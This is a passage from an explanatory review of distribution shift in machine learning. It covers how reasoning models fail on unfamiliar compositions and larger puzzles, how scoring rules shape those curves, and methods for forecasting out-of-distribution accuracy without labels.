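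Changes in length caused equally complete failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters fully right. Given five letters, a model might answer with four. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two much larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on tasks with two operations. Both scored 100% on two-operation tasks, but 0% on tasks with one operation and at most 0.26% on tasks with three.

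Changes in format lowered scores more gradually. The researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the test questions. At a noise level of 5%, LLaMA3-8B's score fell from 100% to 32%. It then roughly halved with every further five points of noise, reaching 1% at 30%. Noise in the letters or the names of the operations did the most harm. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since replacing a letter can remove information needed for the answer.

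Fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen examples quickly restored performance on new combinations. If the unseen examples cover all four-letter strings, that is about 70 examples. New strings of letters were harder to learn, and fine-tuning helped much less when the fine-tuning examples were unlike the test strings.

Zhao and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the training range, and conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside that range. That conclusion seems too broad to draw from tasks with two or three operations. No training example contradicted the rule "after replace, always move". Transformers trained on a narrow range of regression tasks also failed outside it, but those trained on a wide enough range did not. A model trained on hundreds of combinations of many operations might handle new combinations much better.

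The failure was also slightly less complete in some other tests. LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% of new combinations fully right, while the larger Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. When the researchers added a third operation, which reverses the string, small models got 7% to 9% of answers right on two of the new combinations.

### How the scoring rule shapes the curve

Zhao and colleagues also scored the same solutions by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn a model's output into the correct one. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and larger values mean more errors.

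| Test combination | Fully correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 100% | 0 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only new operations | 0% | 0.30 |

Exact-match accuracy collapses at the first change and can't fall any further, while edit distance shows performance declining in steps as the task becomes less familiar. Exact match therefore makes the last three conditions look equally bad, but a reader who saw only edit distance might not realise that almost every solution was wrong.

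Exact scoring can also turn a slow decline into a fast one. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its mistakes are independent. If its accuracy on each step is p, its accuracy on the whole task is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | 99% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole task | 90% | 60% | 35% | 11% | 3% |

Accuracy per step falls by 29 percentage points across the table, while accuracy on the whole task falls by 87. The model gets worse gradually throughout, but a researcher who gave credit only for perfect solutions, with no partial credit, would see a sudden collapse.

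However, compounding does not explain the failure on new combinations in DataAlchemy, where a full solution has about ten tokens. If 13% of the tokens were wrong at random, about a quarter of the solutions would still be perfect, but almost none were. Instead, the models applied the wrong second operation nearly every time. This is a real break in behaviour, which edit distance understates because the intermediate string is still correct.

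Scoring only the final answers can also hide a failure. When Zhao and colleagues trained models only on "replace, then move" and tested them on "move, then replace", the final answers were 100% correct but the intermediate strings were 0% correct. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could follow the old order and still reach the right answer.

### The dispute over puzzles

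In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported a similar collapse in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could increase. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A program checked every move in a model's solution.

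Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room left under their length limits. Including the solution method in the question hardly helped.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came mainly from the design of the tests. One objection was that long solutions exceed output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, or slightly more. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before that, but suggests that they stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes a model output that gives this reason. However, stopping early can't explain wrong moves near the beginning of a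 solution, and Shojaee and colleagues point out in a revised version of their paper that, with eight disks, the first mistake typically came about 40 moves into a solution of 255.

Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so models had been marked wrong for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from their analysis. Accuracy still collapses without them, because it was already very low with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

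In a small trial, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they were usually right. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data. The trial does show that a model can give the correct method for a puzzle even if it can't carry out all 32,767 moves itself. The program may be enough for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but it is weaker evidence that the model can follow a long procedure without mistakes.

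Compounding errors could explain much of the collapse more simply. Suppose a model has a 99.5% chance of making each move correctly, regardless of the number of disks.

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Chance of a perfect solution | 86% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 1% |

The drop looks sudden partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that made a fifth as many mistakes per move would collapse only about two disks later.

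*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. It keeps the number of disks at ten and asks models for only the first c moves, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution won't work. Accuracy still collapses for large c, but it follows the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

Shojaee and colleagues argue against one version of this explanation. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 always choosing the most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of puzzles when choosing partly at random. Randomness in choosing tokens therefore isn't the main cause, but mistakes can still accumulate because the most probable token can also be wrong.

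A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because the first mistake in a long solution would then come at about the same point for any number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12, so its moves seem to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

More recent models also fail on larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size, which differed between puzzles. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Stronger models have appeared since, so the sizes at which these six failed are probably a poor guide to how the best current models would perform.

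Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has such a point, even a smooth one, so finding a threshold is not evidence of a sudden change. They expect a model that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, and interpret a collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But they also note that the chance of success is roughly the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves, so a model that followed the right algorithm and made rare random mistakes would collapse too.

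### Harder tasks and less familiar tasks

Larger puzzles are harder to solve, and they may also be less like anything in the training data. Training on more large puzzles might help if the problem is unfamiliarity, but a model that makes too many mistakes needs to become more reliable or check its work.

Shojaee and colleagues found a hint that models do better on familiar puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Lawsen's explanation is that the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas puzzles with more choices at each step require search. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison can't separate them because the training data are private.

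DataAlchemy better separates the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of its distance from the training data. A task with one operation is easier than a task with two, and a three-letter string is easier than a four-letter one, yet models trained only on the harder versions failed completely on the easier ones. Difficulty can't explain this, so the cause must be distance from the training data. Models also recovered quickly after fine-tuning on a few examples of new combinations, which supports the same conclusion because those examples make a task more familiar without making it easier.

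The Tower of Hanoi with relabelled disks is closer to a test of difficulty, because only the number of moves changes while the rules and the number of disks stay the same. Long lists of moves may still be rarer in training than short ones, so the test does not fully separate difficulty from distribution shift. But the close match to the curve for accumulated errors suggests that length alone accounts for most of the decline. Curves of accuracy against puzzle size therefore mainly reflect difficulty, and researchers should not treat the number of disks as a measure of distribution shift.

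### Changes in what users ask

A common distribution shift occurs when a company trains a model on past requests and new users then ask for different things. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They divided the English requests by time, user group and region, which gave 192 pairs of training and test data.

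Researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each comparison paired a model trained on other requests with a reference model trained on requests from the test group. Both models answered the same 100 new requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. This design largely removes the effect of difficulty, because a hard request is hard for both models.

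The models trained on other requests lost 73% of the comparisons on average. The table gives the results for each kind of shift. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1, and randomly chosen sets of WildChat requests scored 0.96.

| Shift | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later requests | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
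| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Time had a small effect, which grew with the gap between the training and test periods. The other two shifts were far more damaging by this measure. Users were grouped by how early they had started using the service and how many requests they sent per day. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones.

The difference between time and the other shifts is partly due to how the comparisons were designed. In the time comparisons, the reference model's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models' training periods overlapped. In the other comparisons, the two models were trained on data from entirely different groups.

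A loss rate of 73% means that the judge preferred the reference model's answer in 73% of comparisons, not that accuracy fell by 73%. Every loss counts equally, whether the losing answer was slightly worse or useless. If the reference model were always very slightly better, the loss rate would be 100%, although users might hardly notice the difference.

Repeated requests may also have inflated the results for user groups and regions. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test requests out of the reference model's training data. But some heavy users sent many variations of one template, so the model could have trained on requests almost identical to the test requests. Removing these near-copies would show how much of the 87% or 88% comes from a general difference between groups of users.

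Similarity between the requests only partly predicted the loss rate. The user groups were slightly more similar to each other than earlier and later requests were, but their loss rate was twice as high. Similarity was a better predictor within one kind of shift. Requests from Tokyo and California were unusually alike for two regions, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and a model trained on the Tokyo requests lost 77% of its comparisons on the Californian ones, below the regional average of 88%.

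## Forecasting the loss without labels

An ecologist with a new camera soon has thousands of photographs but no labels for them. Statistical distances are more useful as warnings than as forecasts, and fitting an accuracy line requires labels from the new camera. Several methods instead try to estimate the loss of accuracy from models' predictions on the unlabelled photographs.

### Agreement on the line

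Two classifiers agree on a photograph if they give it the same label, whether or not that label is right, so counting agreements requires no correct labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts. When the networks' accuracies fell close to a line, so did the agreement rates of pairs of networks, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. This leads to a forecasting method with three steps:

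1. Run all the networks on the ID and OOD inputs. For each pair, record the share of inputs on which the two networks agree, separately for ID and OOD data.
2. Apply the probit transform to these shares and fit a line across the pairs: Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.
3. Measure a network's ID accuracy, which takes only ID labels, and put it into the same equation in place of ID agreement. The result is a forecast of Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy).

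For CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version CIFAR-10.1, the fit gave a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. On this line, two networks that agree on 95% of the original images agree on about 89% of the new ones. For a network with 90% accuracy on the original images, which is a probit of 1.282, the forecast probit is 0.857 × 1.282 − 0.205 = 0.893, or an accuracy of 81.4%. The line through the networks' true accuracies gives 80.6%, so the forecast is about 0.8 percentage points too high.

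The two lines don't always match this well. For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line would forecast 80.2% for the same network, while the accuracy line gives 75.7%.

A second version of the method, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others. For any pair, it assumes that

average Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × [average Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)].

Suppose two networks with 90% in-distribution accuracy agree on 92% of the original images. The CIFAR-10.1 line predicts that they will agree on 84% of the new ones. If they actually agree on only 80%, the forecast for their average accuracy falls from about 81% to 77%. Three or more networks provide enough pairs to solve for each network's accuracy separately. The networks can even be saved copies from a single training run. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.2 points for one such run on CIFAR-10 and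 3.6 points for one on ImageNet.

A low R² for the agreement line also gives some warning that its forecast may be unreliable. R² was only 0.23 on Camelyon17, where accuracy shows no clear trend, and 0.42 for the new camera traps. A user can calculate R² before relying on a forecast.

The method seems to work only for neural networks. When Baek and colleagues added synthetic fog to CIFAR-10, the accuracies of random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods lay on the same line as those of the networks, but the agreement rates of pairs within each older family followed different lines. Nobody has fully explained why, though part of the reason may be that agreement need not be closely related to accuracy. Two nearest-neighbour classifiers with slightly different settings could agree on 95% of images while each is right about only 40%. Earlier work found that ID agreement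 often roughly equals ID accuracy for networks that differ only in their random seed. However, the agreement line also holds for pairs with different architectures, where this equality fails.

A similar method for language models uses the consistency of one model's answers instead of agreement between models. *Operadic consistency* (2026) fitted a line from consistency to accuracy on eleven models and applied it to a twelfth. Across four sets of questions, the average error was 3.0 points and the largest was 13.1. However, fitting the line required the correct answers to the same questions, which could be used to score the twelfth model directly.

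### Confidence as a forecast

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. It is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that, for example, it correctly labels 80% of the photographs to which it gives 80% confidence. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the simplest forecast of OOD accuracy is average confidence on the OOD data. But networks are often overconfident. Rescaling their outputs can correct this on ID data, but the correction seldom carries over to shifted data.

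Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, instead set a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples above it equals ID accuracy. They then forecast OOD accuracy as the share of OOD examples above it. Suppose a network's accuracy on ID photographs is 80%, and its confidence is above 0.7 for 80% of those photographs. The threshold is then 0.7, and if only 55% of the new photographs exceed it, the forecast is 55%. The photographs above the threshold don't have to be the ones the network gets right, as long as there are equally many of each.

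Garg and colleagues prove that the share of examples below the cut-off matches the error rate in a simple model with one reliable feature and one spurious feature. The classifier makes mistakes only on examples where the spurious feature is misleading, and only these examples can fall below the cut-off. If their share rises from 10% to 40%, both the error rate and the share below the cut-off quadruple, so the forecast stays correct. The forecast can become too optimistic if the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, leaving fewer easy examples.

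Both methods fail when a network assigns high confidence to wrong predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 new photographs show familiar species, and the other 40 show a new species that looks like one in the training data. If the network assigns 95% confidence to all 100 predictions but gets only the first 60 right, its accuracy is 60%. Average confidence forecasts 95%, and the threshold method forecasts 100%. Comparing several networks wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake.

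New kinds of animals and objects caused large errors in practice. In one test, the classes were broad categories of objects, and the shifted data sometimes contained kinds of object missing from training. The threshold method's average error was 10.3 points with familiar kinds and 18.3 with new ones. For average confidence, the errors were 16.1 and 29.9 points.

The next table gives average forecast errors from the experiments of Baek and colleagues, in percentage points.

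| Shifted test data | R² of agreement line | ALine-D | Threshold method | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| New camera traps | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

The threshold method does nearly as well as ALine-D on the first three shifts, and it needs only one network. It is much worse on the last two, and it has no equivalent of the agreement line's R² for spotting unreliable forecasts. But a high R² doesn't guarantee a good forecast, as CIFAR-10.2 shows.

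### Ten methods on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing ten forecasting methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculates the rank correlation between the models' forecast scores and their true accuracies, and counts a method as effective if the correlation is above 0.7.

The agreement method was effective on 20 datasets and the threshold method on 19. Neighbourhood invariance and COTT also did well overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's answer stays the same after small changes to the image. COTT compares the mix of labels that a model predicts on the new data with the true mix in the ID data.

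| Dataset | Threshold | Agreement | COTT | Neighbourhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Objects against new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Camera traps (*Terra Incognita*) | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | −0.51 |
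| Hair colour, blond men only (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.03 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women only (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | −0.79 |

None of the ten methods was effective on either camera-trap dataset or on CelebA. In CelebA's training data, nearly all the people with blond hair are women, so models tend to be confident that a blond man is not blond. COTT's score is strongly negative because COTT would predict low accuracy even for a perfect model. Everyone in this test group is blond, so a perfect model would predict "blond" every time, which is very different from the mix of labels in the ID data.

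Spurious features seem to cause much of the failure, and the narrowness of these test groups is probably not the main problem. When Yu and colleagues split another dataset by class, which also gives narrow groups but without a strong spurious feature, four of the five methods they tried still worked well.

Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of forecast errors, since a method can rank models correctly and still overestimate every model's accuracy by 20 points. A high rank correlation is also harder to achieve when the models have similar accuracies. Earlier studies often reported correlations above 0.95, but some compared only models with the same architecture. Forecasts may also be less reliable under stronger shifts, when users need them most. On corrupted ImageNet images, neighbourhood invariance became less reliable as the corruption grew more severe.

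### Adapting the network first

Adapting a network to the shifted data without labels can make its accuracy easier to forecast. Kim and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17 using TENT, a method that adjusts a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions on the new images more confident. With TENT, R² rose from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. The average error of ALine-D fell from 13.5 to 2.3 points, and that of the threshold method from 14.9 to 3.0.

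These forecasts are for the adapted networks, so someone who has to keep the original network can't use them. The adapted networks were also more accurate, with an average error rate of 14% instead of 34%. Adaptation didn't improve the forecasts on the camera traps, where the error of ALine-D was 2.8 points before TENT and 3.0 after. R² for agreement also depended on the adaptation method. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it reached 0.99 when the networks recalculated the statistics in their normalisation layers, but only 0.46 with a method that adapted just the final classifier.

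### Scores from familiar data alone

Some recent methods don't use the shifted data at all. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of the cloud of points that each class forms in a network's internal features. The first is the cloud's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which it varies in ways that matter for the task. The second is its "utility", which is low when the network compresses the class inefficiently. Low values may indicate that a network relies on a few specialised features.

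The researchers compared pairs of ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. They froze each network and trained a new classifier on its features for each of nine other datasets, such as flowers and aircraft. When one network scored better on both measures, it did better on the new dataset in 73% of 126 comparisons. The network with higher ImageNet accuracy did better only 37% of the time.

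Eight of the 14 pairs in this count came from the RegNet family of networks. The geometric measures were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons for the three pairs of vision transformers. The measures also forecast how useful the features are for new classes, once someone has labelled examples of those classes. In-distribution accuracy was still the best predictor on corrupted images of familiar classes.

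Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare a model's outputs for two chest X-rays of the same patient with its outputs for X-rays of different patients:

score = 1 − (average squared difference, same patient) / (average squared difference, different patients).

Across 44 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.86 with performance on three outside collections, but only 0.31 on a fourth. On average, it ranked the models much better than the threshold and agreement methods did. But on the first three collections, ID performance alone had a slightly higher correlation with OOD performance on the probit scale, at 0.79 to 0.83 compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the score.

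Geometric summaries can also miss differences in how networks compute their answers. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, note that two networks can have almost the same internal features on familiar data but reach them by different routes. They score a network by comparing these routes, or circuits, across kinds of image. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, against 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare features. Their proof that the score ranks models correctly assumes that more robust models have higher scores, which is much of what a user would want to establish.

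A score that uses only ID data is the same whether the next hospital is almost identical to the training hospital or completely different. It can help a user choose between models, but it can't forecast how much accuracy the chosen model will lose.

### Monitoring a model in use

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied models in use at a company, where correct labels often arrive weeks late. In one example, a model predicts which customers of a music service will cancel, and the records suddenly show less listening. Customers may really be listening less, which means more of them will cancel, or a fault in the data pipeline may have replaced some customers' listening figures with zeros while their behaviour stayed the same. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases.

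The researchers compared two ways of estimating a model's current performance from older, labelled records. The model was a set of decision trees rather than a deep network. Importance weighting gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, which assumes that customers have changed. Optimal transport matches old records to new ones and assigns their labels to the new ones, which assumes that only the way customer data are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines missed cancellations and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1.

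| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data pipeline | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but when the assumption was false, it did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore use pipeline records, such as logs of failed table joins, to identify faults. They reproduce these faults in the old data and reweight the data to match the current customers. This usually gave better estimates than either method alone, but in a twelve-week simulation it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The labels that would have revealed the fall took 37 days to arrive.

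### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Without assumptions about how labels depend on inputs, no method can forecast accuracy reliably from unlabelled data. Take any classifier f and any set of shifted inputs, and consider two possibilities:

- The correct label of every shifted input x is f(x), so OOD accuracy is 100%.
- The correct label of every shifted input x is some class other than f(x), so OOD accuracy is 0%.

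The in-distribution data and the shifted inputs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same forecast for both. That forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases. The agreement line is also the same in both, so even a perfect agreement line can't rule out the second case.

Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the in-distribution data and the shifted inputs determine out-of-distribution accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave one possible relation between shifted inputs and labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because it gives a more precise picture of the inputs but can't show which of the possible relations produced the labels.

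Covariate shift is one assumption that can be enough to forecast the loss without labels, provided the shifted inputs lie inside the training range. Importance weighting then estimates the loss correctly, given enough data.

The choice of assumption can matter even for mild shifts. Suppose a classifier calls patients ill if a test is positive. The test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and half the patients in the training data are ill, so the classifier's accuracy is 80%. At a new clinic, 84% of tests are positive. If the test's positive rates among ill and healthy patients are unchanged (label shift), 90% of the clinic's patients are ill and accuracy rises to 88%. If instead patients with a given test result are as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift), accuracy falls to 77%. The clinic can't tell which assumption holds from the test results alone.

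Methods can still do well if their assumptions fit the shifts that usually occur in practice. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), for example, finds the distribution closest to the ID data that matches chosen statistics of the new inputs, and reports OOD error estimates 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. But users can't confirm from the unlabelled data alone that a method's assumptions hold.

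Accuracy on new data can also be estimated from a small labelled sample. If a model's true accuracy at a new camera is 80%, labelling 100 randomly chosen photographs gives an estimate with a standard error of four percentage points, and labelling 400 halves that error. The estimate is less precise than the best label-free forecasts, but its reliability doesn't depend on the kind of shift.
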